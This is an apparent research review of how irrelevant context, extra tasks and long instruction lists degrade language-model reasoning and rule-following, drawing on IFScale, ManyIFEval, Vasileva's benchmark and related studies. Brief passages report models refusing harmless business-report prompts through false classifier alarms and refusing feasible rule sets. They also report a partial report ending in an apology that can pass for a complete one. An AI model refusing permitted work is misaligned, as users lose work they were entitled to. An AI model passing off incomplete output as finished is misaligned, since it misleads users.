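If shorter reasoning causes the loss, longer reasoning should undo it. The researchers took the reasoning traces that models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the prompt, appended "Wait, let's check everything again", and let the models continue, once with the plays still in the prompt and once with them removed.

| Olympiad problems | Gemma 4 31B: accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Qwen3.5-27B: accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
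|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Shakespeare | 67.0% | 6,252 | 67.8% | 16,415 |
| Recheck, plays kept | 68.3% | 8,058 | 68.5% | 18,191 |
| Recheck, plays removed | 71.8% | 10,301 | 69.3% | 19,865 |
| Alone | 72.7% | 9,240 | 74.5% | 28,771 |

Gemma 4 31B recovered most of its loss, but only when the plays were removed. This suggests that irrelevant text makes the models' checks less effective as well as rarer, but the models also checked for longer once the text was removed, which may be why they did better. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less and was still almost 9,000 tokens short of its usual length, so its result is also consistent with shorter reasoning being the cause. The researchers didn't run this test with a second problem in the prompt, the case that shorter reasoning explains least well.

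Asking for more effort at the start had mixed results. The prompt demanded "absolute maximum" reasoning effort and a thorough test of every step. When the problem came after Shakespeare, this prompt raised accuracy from 67.0% to 70.9% for Gemma 4 31B and from 67.8% to 70.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.8% for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen3.5-27B improved while writing slightly fewer tokens, and gpt-oss-120b got worse while writing 14% more. With 400 problems, changes of two or three points could easily be chance. The prompt also didn't reduce the shortening, at least for gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning with this prompt was still 51% shorter after Shakespeare than on the problem alone.

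Training a model on prompts with irrelevant text restored most of its reasoning length but hardly reduced the accuracy loss. The researchers took OLMo 3 7B after its first stage of reasoning training and trained it further on a tenth of the same examples, most of them preceded by Shakespeare or unrelated conversation. They then tested it on MATH500 with three kinds of irrelevant text in the prompt. Before this training, its reasoning was 34% shorter on average with the irrelevant text than without, and its accuracy was 3.6 points lower. Afterwards, its reasoning was only 6% shorter, but its accuracy was still 3.4 points lower.

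This is the clearest sign that shorter reasoning isn't the whole explanation, even when the added text is irrelevant. The losses are small, and a model trained to write longer traces may imitate checking without catching more errors. But if so, the number of tokens is a poor measure of useful reasoning, and returning the traces to their original length won't be enough to restore accuracy.

### Work to do compared with text to ignore

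A second problem differs from a Shakespeare play in other ways besides the work it requires, so a cleaner test keeps the prompt's text the same and changes only whether the model has to act on it. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) did this by alternating the words of a sentence with the numbers and symbols of sums, as in "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender". The model either ignored or solved the sums, then answered a question about the sentence.

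Implausible sentences caused the trouble, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender, where a careless reader would swap the roles. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made more mistakes on most types of implausible sentence when they had to solve the sums than when they could ignore them, though o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100%. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 did worse with sums added than on the sentence alone, but there was no clear difference between solving the sums and ignoring them. The researchers discarded trials with a wrong sum, so a model couldn't do well by skipping the arithmetic. None of the seven models is recent.

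Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested two newer models on counting. They first found the longest row of identical items each model could usually count exactly, which was 89 items for Claude Sonnet 5. Then they put a second task before the row. The controls were a reading question and a grid puzzle of matched length with its answer printed in the prompt.

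With the controls, the limit stayed at 90% to 103% of its usual value. Adding a real task, following a chain of pointers in which each entry gives the location of the next, lowered Claude Sonnet 5's limit much further, to 67% in all five repeats. Gemini 3.7 Flash's limit fell to 81% when the model also had to apply a recolouring rule to a grid, but the matched control gave 91%, and the two results are too close to tell apart.

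Other second tasks did no more harm to the counting than the controls did. But with the grid rule, Claude Sonnet 5 kept 89% of its counting limit and got the grid right only 65% of the time, even though it could handle much larger grids alone. Scoring only the counting would have missed this loss. Dai and Fan rightly call the evidence limited, since they found only one harmful task per model, and only one of the two was clearly worse than its control.

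The demands of the extra task also matter. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters a small job alongside a reasoning problem. On mathematics word problems, remembering three words left accuracy unchanged (88.3% without the job and 88.5% with it). Arithmetic lowered it by 3.2 points and counting keywords by 6.1. On analogy puzzles, where the models scored only 45.0% without an extra job, remembering the words and doing arithmetic each lowered accuracy by 6.5 points.

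In the same word problems, text that the models could ignore did little harm unless it resembled the problem they had to solve. Chen and colleagues also found that filler about grass and sky barely changed success rates when the number of items stayed the same. The 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare seem to be an exception, perhaps because that is far more text, or because shorter reasoning does more harm on Olympiad problems.

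The size of an extra task therefore seems to affect accuracy more than reasoning length. Deng and colleagues found that "1+1=?" shortened reasoning about as much as a hard problem did, whereas here a trivial task sometimes didn't reduce accuracy and a slightly harder one reduced it by several points. Differences in the models and problems used could also explain this, because no experiment has measured how the same extra tasks affect both accuracy and reasoning length.

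### The 2024 test of unrelated conversation

Before reasoning models existed, researchers had noticed that unrelated conversation could make a model's answers worse. In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) placed up to six completed exchanges on one task, such as summarising news articles, before a question on another. They wrote the correct responses into the conversation history, so the model's own earlier mistakes couldn't mislead it.

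After six news summaries, accuracy on abstract algebra fell by 8% for GPT-4, 10% for GPT-3.5, 19% for Llama-2-7B and 23% for Mistral-7B. These are relative changes on a test of 99 questions, so GPT-4's drop from 58.6% amounts to about four questions. GPT-3.5's drop was smaller than its margin of error. With no history, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B scored 28% and 21%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Other histories sometimes helped. For example, Mistral-7B did 12% better on algebra after classifying film reviews. When the final task was classifying a film review, unrelated histories changed accuracy by between −5% and +3%.

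Some of the losses were formatting errors, which became more common for some models after a change of task. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), a later study of models that handle images, compares a history of a different task with a history of the same one. This comparison isolates the change of task, but it also makes the loss look larger, because a history of the same task gives the model worked examples.

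The 2024 results show little more than that unrelated exchanges can affect an answer. None of the four models wrote a long reasoning trace, so we can't tell from these results whether the history shortened their reasoning. The programming results for Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b, which each lost 6 points after an unrelated conversation, are much better evidence about recent models.

### Two problems at one token position

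Another early test looked for a limit on how much a model can compute before it writes a single token. A model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers, which limits how many steps it can do one after another. In principle, it could still work on two problems at the same time in the same layers.

To test this, researchers trained GPT-3.5 to answer with one number and no written working. In one task, the prompt gave a table that matched each number from 1 to 30 with another, and the model had to apply it repeatedly, for example by looking up 3 and then looking up the result. With one table, it managed up to six lookups, though its accuracy fell gradually with more lookups. With two tables, it had to do a series of lookups in each and add the two results. It could do one lookup in each table but failed at two in each, even when the tables contained only six numbers.

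Arithmetic gave a similar result. The model could follow five alternating additions and multiplications on one pile of rocks. With two piles, it could handle three operations on one and one on the other, but did poorly with three and two. The total number of steps it could handle was about the same for two problems as for one, or smaller, as if both drew on the same limited computation.

That doesn't prove that the computation is shared. Adding the two results is an extra step, and a model that fails to learn a skill from around a thousand examples might learn it from more. The researchers called their results preliminary. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports that when a prompt contains examples of several different tasks, models can perform them in a single pass, with an output that reflects all of them. The two findings are compatible if models can run several short processes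 in parallel but not several long ones.

The limit does little to explain why a current reasoning model does worse on two Olympiad problems. Such a model writes out its steps and can finish one problem before starting the next, so it never has to solve both at the same token. The limit could matter more when a single word has to satisfy several rules, because the model can't spread that work over separate answers.

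## Keyword lists: from 500 instructions in 2025 to thousands in 2026

A model can sometimes satisfy different rules for the same text in different parts of it. If a prompt asks for a report that includes "tariff" and "payroll", the model can put each word in its own sentence. Required words are also easy to count and check, so researchers have used them to test how many instructions a model can follow at once.

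*Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could write a sentence containing between 3 and 20 given words. GPT-3.5 included every word 98% of the time when there were three and 13% of the time when there were fifteen. If each word had stayed as easy to include as in the lists of three, the independence baseline for fifteen would be about 90% (0.98^5), so each word was harder to include in the longer lists. On recipes with 15 required ingredients, having the model write a second text with the words it had missed, then merge the two, raised Llama-2-7B's all-correct rate from 5% to 98%.

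### How IFScale works

A much larger test, IFScale, followed in July 2025. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words verbatim. The words came from the annual reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. After removing near-synonyms, the researchers kept the 500 words that were hardest for a small model to produce, which range from "debt" and "cloud" to "subrogation" and "electromyography".

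A program searches the report for each word, ignoring capitalization. Neither "customers" nor "customer-driven" counts as "customer". The score is per-task accuracy, averaged over five runs at each list length. Shorter lists are random samples, balanced for difficulty, but a list of 500 uses the whole vocabulary, so all five of its runs require the same words.

The model had to try again if it refused, wrote a bare list of words, or produced a report that a second model judged incoherent. The scores therefore cover only the reports that passed these checks and don't show how many attempts a model needed.

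### The scores in 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 500 keywords, with 68.9%. These scores are now out of date, but they show how differently models of the same period behaved.

| Model | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high effort | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Grok 3 | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
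| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three ways accuracy declines as the keyword list grows. In *threshold decay*, accuracy stays near 100% up to 150 keywords or more and then drops, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. In *linear decay*, it falls steadily, as with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *exponential decay*, it falls steeply at first and then levels off at 7% to 15%, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout.

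The first two shapes are hard to tell apart. GPT-4.1 also stayed above 95% up to 100 words before it declined, so it may just have had a lower threshold. The supposed floor in the third shape looks different when percentages are converted to word counts.

| Required words included | 50 requested | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 98 | 212 | 345 |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 50 | 98 | 217 | 172 |
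| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 50 | 95 | 200 | 200 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39 | 43 | 42 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27 | 27 | 23 | 34 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 40 of the required words no matter how many the prompt requested, so its accuracy fell as the list got longer. With 1,000 words, it would presumably have scored about 4%. It took 9.3 seconds to write a report with 10 required words and 10.5 seconds to write one with 500, so its reports were probably about the same length regardless of the list.

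o4-mini included fewer words when asked for 500 than when asked for 250, and its average response time fell from 436 seconds to 29. It seems to have reasoned much less about the longest list. Response times also depend on how busy the servers are, but that is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference. More reasoning helped o3, which scored 51.6% at medium effort and 62.8% at high effort on 500 words. Switching on reasoning raised Claude Opus 4 from 44.6% to 52.1% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4 from 42.9% to 39.9%, and the runs varied so much that neither change means a great deal.

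Llama 4 Maverick averaged 27.7% with 500 keywords, with a standard deviation of 40 points across five runs. One report containing every keyword and four containing about a tenth of them would give almost exactly those figures. The model could have pasted the keyword list into one report without the checks catching it.

### Early words, missing words and altered words

Models tended to miss fewer words near the top of the list. Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured this by dividing the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third, so a ratio of 2 means the model missed late words twice as often as early ones. The ratio was usually highest at around 150 to 200 words and fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models on the longest lists. The researchers conclude that models given too many words make errors more evenly across the list, and that putting important instructions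 first then helps less.

That conclusion is doubtful for the weakest models, because the ratio can't get very high when a model misses nearly every word. A model that misses 90% of the early words can miss at most 100% of the late ones, which gives a ratio of 1.11. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratio at 500 words was 1.17, and its overall score was 8.5%. If it scored about the same on the middle third, it included roughly 16% of the early words and 1% of the late ones, so the order of the list mattered a great deal.

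The ratio is unreliable when a model makes few errors. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio of 0.17 at 100 words is based on about eight missed words across all five runs.

The researchers also separated *omissions*, where the word is absent, from *modifications*, where the model writes a variant such as "strategic" for "strategy". With 50 words, GPT-4o altered almost twice as many as it left out. With 500, it left out 14 for every one it altered, while Llama 4 Scout left out 35 and o3 and GPT-4.1 left out five or six.

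The method probably undercounts modifications, because it recognises a variant only if the text matches at least the first 80% of the required word's letters. "Accountable" matches only the first 9 of the 14 letters in "accountability", so under this rule it would count as an omission, although the researchers use this pair to illustrate a modification. The shift towards omissions is too large for this to explain, but the exact ratios are less certain.

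### The 2026 rerun

Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a May 2026 rerun on newer models, and Arize has released the code and data. The article concludes that long instruction files are now "a verification problem". Arize sells tools for this kind of problem, which monitor and evaluate AI applications.

Arize first repeated the original test on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same prompt, the same 500 words and five runs at each list length. The scores were within 3 percentage points of the originals on short lists and within about 10 points at 500 words. The company attributes the larger gap to noise. That is plausible for Claude Sonnet 4, whose runs varied widely in 2025, but less so for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores at 500 words had a standard deviation of only 2.6 points. The curves still had the same shape,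 so a change in the test is unlikely to explain the newer models' results.

The newer models scored 100% on the full list of 500. To find their limits, Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words.

| Model | Where it began to fail | Main kind of failure | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 750 words | left words out, nearly half of them at 2,000 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | before 5,000, where it included about half | refused, or left words out | 1,326 |
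| Gemini 3.1 Pro | beyond 5,000 | used up its output on reasoning | 120 |
| GPT-5.5 | beyond 5,000 | stopped partway and apologised | 92 |

GPT-5.5 held 99% accuracy on lists of up to 5,000 keywords, except for a dip at 4,000. At 5,000 keywords, that still means about 50 are missing, so a user who needs every one would have to check the report.

Arize calls the improvement tenfold, from an old limit of 200 to 300 words to a new one of about 2,000. The gain ranges from about threefold for DeepSeek V4 Pro to twentyfold for GPT-5.5. The exact limits are uncertain because the experiment, which cost $209 in total, included few runs. GPT-5.5's 92 calls covered every list length as well as the trial runs. Claude Opus 4.7 had many more calls, but most came from retries and from judging the reports.

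The longer lists also differ from the original in vocabulary. Jaroslawicz and colleagues chose business terms and balanced them for difficulty, while a list of 10,000 words has to include many that fit less naturally into a business report. This would make the new test harder, if anything, so it doesn't undermine the improvement. The perfect scores at 500 are the strongest evidence of improvement because they use the original words.

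Arize said it hoped to turn the work into a formal paper. As of early December 2026, neither that paper nor an independent rerun of the longer lists seems to have appeared.

### New ways to fail

In 2025, models mostly failed by leaving words out. DeepSeek V4 Pro still did, but the other three had additional problems on the longest lists.

Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes spent its entire output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. With lists of questions, by contrast, models reasoned less about each question as the list grew. A higher output limit might have helped, though Arize didn't report trying one.

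GPT-5.5 sometimes started a report and then stopped with an apology. In one case, it wrote that the report "cannot be produced in full within the practical response limits of this interface". The objection is reasonable, because if one word in four is required, a report with 5,000 required words has to be 20,000 words long, or about 27,000 tokens. At this size, the test measures whether a model will write at such length as well as whether it can keep track of instructions. A partial report is also easy to mistake for a complete one, because the apology comes after pages of normal text.

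Claude Opus 4.7 often refused before writing anything. Arize believes a safety classifier, a program that screens requests for dangerous content, reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". The prompt only asked for a business report, so these were false alarms. They became more frequent as the list grew, even when Arize chose innocuous words. The company ran the vocabulary through OpenAI's moderation tool to remove suspicious words, but still had to retry many requests.

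If the classifier reacts to combinations, long lists are especially likely to trigger it. A list of 500 words contains about 125,000 pairs, and a list of 5,000 contains about 12.5 million. But Arize didn't publish refusal rates for each list length, and it inferred the cause from outside, so this explanation is a guess.

GPT-5.5's partial reports lower its score because they lack most of the required words. But Claude Opus 4.7's curve excludes its refusals, so the curve overstates how often a user would get a usable report on the first try.

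### What a keyword score measures

Each keyword is a local requirement. Once the model has written "tariff", it no longer has to track that instruction, because nothing it writes later can break it. It can work down the list, which is still in its context, and build a sentence around every few words. Li, Wang and colleagues' repair step worked so well for the same reason, since adding the missing words needn't disturb the ones already there.

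The score doesn't include the quality of the report, so Jaroslawicz and colleagues had o4-mini separately rate each report's coherence from 1 to 10, including the reports they had rejected. Most models' reports stayed about as coherent as the lists grew, but those of o3 and o4-mini fell below 6, the minimum for an acceptable report. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, or about three for each required word, including the word itself. Grok 3's reports were about as short but stayed coherent, so short length doesn't fully explain the drop.

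Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that this need for coherence makes the number of words a poor measure of load. Every word has to fit into the same text as all the others, so the model can't just copy out the list. A longer list therefore makes the writing harder as well as adding instructions.

To avoid this, Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini meaningless text and a list of rules that each replace one word with another. A program checks every place where a rule applies, and no replacement affects whether another is correct. The model could handle about 37 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. On IFScale, the same model scored 94% with 10 required words and 66% with 50. A model's limit can therefore differ greatly between tasks, even when every instruction concerns a single word.

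Arize suggests that developers can now write much longer *skills files*, the instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of job. It also warns that a model that includes named words won't necessarily follow every other kind of instruction. Real instruction files contain rules about when to act and what to avoid, and *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) found that adding irrelevant rules from such files made models less likely to follow the others. Being able to include many keywords also doesn't mean a model can follow as many rules that constrain the whole text. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and four other models almost never wrote a short essay that obeyed all 80 rules they were given, most of them about single words but some about length and structure.

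## Mixed rules for one text: independent failures or conflicts between rules

Prompts for real documents often combine required keywords with rules about the whole text, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Models can follow far fewer of these mixed rules at once than keyword requirements alone. Researchers explain this in two ways. One is that the model has a separate chance of breaking each rule, so every added rule makes a perfect response less likely. The other is that following some rules makes others harder to follow.

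### Up to ten rules: ManyIFEval and StyleMBPP

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada and colleagues built two benchmarks that keep the task the same and vary only the number of rules. ManyIFEval has 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well, each with 1 to 10 rules from a pool of 15. The rules include a set number of bullet points, a minimum length and a ban on commas. StyleMBPP has 500 short Python problems, each with 1 to 6 rules about code style. The researchers avoided combinations of rules that conflict and used programs to check whether each rule was followed.

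The models are now old, but the results show how the two scores relate. The last column of this ManyIFEval table is the per-task accuracy at *k* = 10 raised to the tenth power.

| Model | Per-task accuracy, *k* = 1 | Per-task accuracy, *k* = 10 | All-correct rate, *k* = 10 | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 98% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
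| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 2% | 6% |

Harada and colleagues refined this calculation by using a separate success rate for each rule. When they multiplied the rates for rules given alone, their prediction of how often all ten rules would be followed was off by 34 percentage points on average. The error fell to 2 points when they used the rates for the same rules in prompts of ten. So each rule was harder to follow alongside others, but the failures combined almost as if they were independent.

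The second calculation needs results from ten-rule prompts, so it can't predict them. To predict them, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a curve relating the chance of a perfect response to the number of rules. When fitted to prompts with up to nine rules, the curve missed the ten-rule result by 3 points on average. The average error was 9 points when the curve was fitted to prompts with up to seven rules, and 15 points with up to five. About 500 responses were enough for a stable curve on ManyIFEval, and about 300 on StyleMBPP.

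Extrapolation worked much worse on StyleMBPP. Curves fitted to prompts with up to three rules gave predictions for six rules that had a correlation of only 0.28 with the actual results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's all-correct rate fell from 29% with five rules to 1% with six, while GPT-4o's stayed at 68%.

A single rule caused most of Claude's drop. Claude kept every line of code within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when the other five rules were added. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 99% and 20%. Harada and colleagues don't explain the drop, but another of the six rules asks for the MIT License notice, and the usual layout of that notice has a line of 78 characters. Putting it in a Python comment adds a "#" and a space, which makes 80. A model that reproduces the notice from memory would break the line limit almost every time, though a careful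 programmer could easily obey both rules.

This case also shows that average accuracy per rule can be a poor guide to the all-correct rate. Claude followed 80% of the rules at *k* = 6, which would give an all-correct rate of 26% if every rule were equally hard. The actual rate was 1% because Claude almost always broke one particular rule.

The choice of grader matters even more. Programs passed 21% of GPT-4o's responses to ten-rule prompts. When GPT-4o graded them itself, it passed 66%.

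### Up to twelve rules: Vasileva's benchmark

Vasileva tested 15 newer models on 36 types of rule, with 1 to 12 rules per prompt. Programs checked all the rules and, as described earlier, removed impossible sets before the test. Averaged over the models, the share of rules obeyed closely follows a simple formula:

per-task accuracy ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each added rule lowers per-task accuracy to 92.2% of its previous value, which gives 56% with four rules, 41% with eight and 29% with twelve. Vasileva fitted this formula to results for up to eight rules, and its predictions for nine to twelve rules were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual averages. The all-correct rate fell much faster, from 71% with one rule to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve.

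The average hides large differences between models. The next table gives the smallest *k* at which each of the leading models produced a perfect response less than half the time.

| Model | All-correct rate falls below 50% at | Per-task accuracy, *k* = 1 | Per-task accuracy, *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 rules | 98.4% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 78.9% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 90.5% | 30.2% |
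| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 80.3% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 78.1% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 3 | 77.6% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 80.8% | 12.1% |

Of the other eight models, seven fell below 50% at two rules and Kimi K2.6 at one.

Some of these limits are probably too low, because most models could write only 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 could write 16,384, and would have ranked tenth instead of second with the smaller allowance. DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit rose from three rules to five when it was allowed more tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro also refused about half of the prompts they failed whose rules could all be met, so their scores partly measure their tendency to refuse.

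The order of the rules in the prompt had almost no effect on success, unlike the order of questions in an exam or words in a keyword list. Vasileva shuffled the rules in every prompt, and a rule's position explained less than 0.5% of the variation in success at any set size.

### Which rules fail first

Rules about structure and sentence order lost about twice as much of their original success rate per added rule as rules about particular words and letters. The averages below cover all set sizes and all 15 models.

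| Rule | Obeyed when given alone | Average over all set sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Never use a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include several given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Spell a word with the first letters of the sentences | 99% | 50% |
| Keep every word within a range of lengths | 82% | 47% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
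| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |
| Never repeat a word | 47% | 28% |

Models usually understood the rules they broke. The programs also gave partial credit, so a 48-word response fails a rule requiring exactly 50 words but scores 0.96. On the rule against repeating words, the average partial score was 79% but the pass rate was only 28%. Vasileva found that compliance tended to deteriorate fastest for rules with a large gap between partial score and pass rate (a rank correlation of −0.58), and concludes that models struggle most with rules they have to track throughout the text. On this account, tracking uses up a limited resource that is also needed to follow the other rules.

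Small error rates that compound over a text could produce much of the same pattern. Kutomanov points out that a rule such as "no commas" applies to every part of the text, so a single slip breaks it. If a model has a 99% chance of following such a rule at each word, it has a 55% chance of following it throughout a 60-word text (0.99^60). If adding other rules lowers the chance at each word to 98%, the chance for the whole text falls to 30%. This compounding doesn't affect a rule that the model only has to satisfy once, such as including a table.

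The model can't go back to change a word in its final text, so to follow a counting rule it has to plan the total in advance or count as it goes. Any change of wording that another rule requires can then make the count wrong.

The explanation doesn't fit every rule, however. Models avoided a given letter 47% of the time when that was the only rule and 45% of the time in sets of eight or more, although the rule requires attention to every word and Vasileva lists it among those that deteriorate fastest. Most violations in the text itself came in the first fifth of the response, so models tended to break the rule early or not at all. Many other failures were refusals whose explanations contained the forbidden letter.

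### Testing the claim of independence

Vasileva describes failures as nearly independent, but the headline figures seem to contradict this. At *k* = 8, models obeyed 40.7% of individual rules. If failures were independent, models would obey all eight rules about 0.08% of the time (0.407⁸). They actually did so 5.7% of the time, about 70 times as often.

Much of this gap comes from averaging over unequal models. Suppose one model obeys each rule 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Their average is 50%, which gives a rate of 0.5^8, or 0.4%, for obeying all eight rules. But the first model obeys all eight 43% of the time and the second almost never, so their actual average is about 22%. In Vasileva's data, per-task accuracy at *k* = 8 ranges from 12.1% to 80.2%. Calculated separately for each model, the expected all-correct rate is 17% for GPT-5.5 and well under 1% for most of the others,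 with an average of about 1.5%.

Differences in difficulty between prompts raise the figure further, because a model follows all eight rules far more often when they are easy than when they are hard. Differences in difficulty between the rules within a prompt lower it. If a model follows one rule 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, it follows both 9% of the time, compared with 25% for two rules that it follows 50% of the time each.

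Averaging over models can't be the whole explanation, because individual models also obeyed every rule more often than the simple calculation predicts. Claude Opus 4.7 obeyed 80.2% of the rules at *k* = 5, which predicts an all-correct rate of 33%. Its actual all-correct rate first fell below 50% at six rules, so it must have been at least 50% at five. GPT-5.5 obeyed 85.8% of the rules at *k* = 6, which predicts 40%, but its actual rate must also have been at least 50%. Either some prompts were much easier than others for these models, or their failures clustered in the same responses.

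Some clustering comes from how the test works. Models had to put their final text between two tags to mark the part the program should check. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only 47% of its responses. When the tags were missing, the program checked the whole output, including any reasoning, so many rules could fail together. A refusal also breaks many rules at once.

Vasileva tested independence more directly by measuring the correlation between failures on each pair of rules, separately for each model and set size. The average correlation over 601 pairs was 0.067, and 54% of the pairs had a correlation within 0.05 of zero. The highest correlations, around 0.5, were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text, such as an exact number of sentences and an acrostic, where the first letters of the sentences spell a word.

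These correlations are weak, but their effect adds up over many rules. If every pair had a correlation of 0.067, the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated outcomes, would raise the expected 1.5% to about 2.7%. The average correlation also depends on which rules are in the pool. Vasileva's earlier version of the study, with 30 rule types and 14 models, found an average of only 0.017. In a separate test, where models had to select objects in a picture according to several rules, the correlation was 0.89, probably because a model that misreads the picture breaks nearly every rule.

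One comparison in the study doesn't show whether the rules fail independently or conflict. Vasileva calculated an independence baseline and found the actual all-correct rate 26 points above it at *k* = 1, with the gap shrinking to 1 point at *k* = 12. With only one rule, the two figures should match exactly because no other rule is involved. They differ because the baseline uses each rule's average success rate over all set sizes, which is usually lower than its success rate when it is the only rule.

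More seriously, a correlation between failures can miss interference altogether. In StyleMBPP, the licence notice may well make models break the line limit. But models almost always include the notice, so the correlation between the two failures would be near zero even if the notice caused every violation of the line limit. To detect such interference, researchers have to compare how often a model follows one rule with and without the other in the prompt.

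Failures were also nearly independent in the newest test, *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave 14 models conversations in which the user added one to three format rules over 4 to 10 turns. The researchers kept only conversations in which a strong model had obeyed every rule in at least one of eight attempts, so every set of rules was possible to follow. The average rate of obeying all the rules fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. All 14 models did better than they would have if failures were independent, by about 3 percentage points with two rules and 6 with three. The researchers attribute this to some tasks being harder than others.

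Individual rules didn't get harder to follow in that test. Per-task accuracy stayed between 33% and 40%, and models obeyed rules given in the first turn as often as rules given just before the final response. Three rules may be too few to show the decline that Vasileva found. Independence describes how failures combine, so it doesn't explain why a model that obeys 72% of rules given alone obeys only 41% of them in sets of eight.

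### When the rules contradict each other

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, attribute the failures to conflicts between particular rules. They added up to 20 rules, drawn from a pool of 22, to requests for advice and measured the share of rules that three models obeyed. With one rule, all three scored about 96%. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

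The rule requiring the whole response to be in JSON, a data format for computer programs, caused the most conflicts. In one example with eight rules, GPT-5-mini wrote valid JSON and broke four other rules. Two of those were impossible to obey, because a JSON object can't be followed by a separate "Summary:" line or contain a real "Assumptions" heading. The other two required a short first line and text entirely in lower case. The model could have obeyed both, since JSON can start with a brace on its own line and contain only lower-case letters, though the researchers blame JSON for these failures as well.

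Anand and Chattaraj, unlike Vasileva, chose the rules at random and left contradictions in, because real prompts contain them too. The 22 rules form 231 pairs, 15 of which are impossible to satisfy. Nine of those involve the JSON rule, and another requires both at most 50 words and at least 150. The chance that a given pair appears in a stack of 20 rules is (20 × 19)/(22 × 21), or 82%. On average, a stack of 20 therefore contains about 12 impossible pairs, and a stack of eight contains almost two.

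A user would have to drop at least four of the 22 rules to remove every contradiction, so no response could obey all the rules in a stack of 20. If the stack includes the JSON rule, a model can obey at most about 16 of the 20 rules on average if it ignores that rule, and about 11 if it follows it. Sonnet's 60% is 12 rules out of 20, which is much better relative to those limits than to a perfect score.

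GPT-5-mini obeyed only four of the 22 rules, so contradictions can't explain its result. A blank response would score about the same. It has no capital letters, no question marks, no "however" and fewer than 50 words, so it satisfies at least four rules, or 18%. GPT-5-mini may often have used up its output on reasoning, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with very long keyword lists, though the scores alone can't confirm this. On programming tasks, GPT-5-mini obeyed 44% of 20 rules, about the same as Sonnet, so it isn't always the weakest of the three.

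To look for conflicts between rules that could logically both be obeyed, the researchers tested every pair by itself. They compared the share of responses that obeyed both rules with the product of the separate rates for each rule. These are some of Sonnet's worst results on pairs they consider possible to obey together.

| Pair of rules | First alone | Second alone | Both expected | Both obeyed |
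|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five bullet points; an "Assumptions" section with at least two items | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Valid JSON; exactly three numbered citations | 100% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
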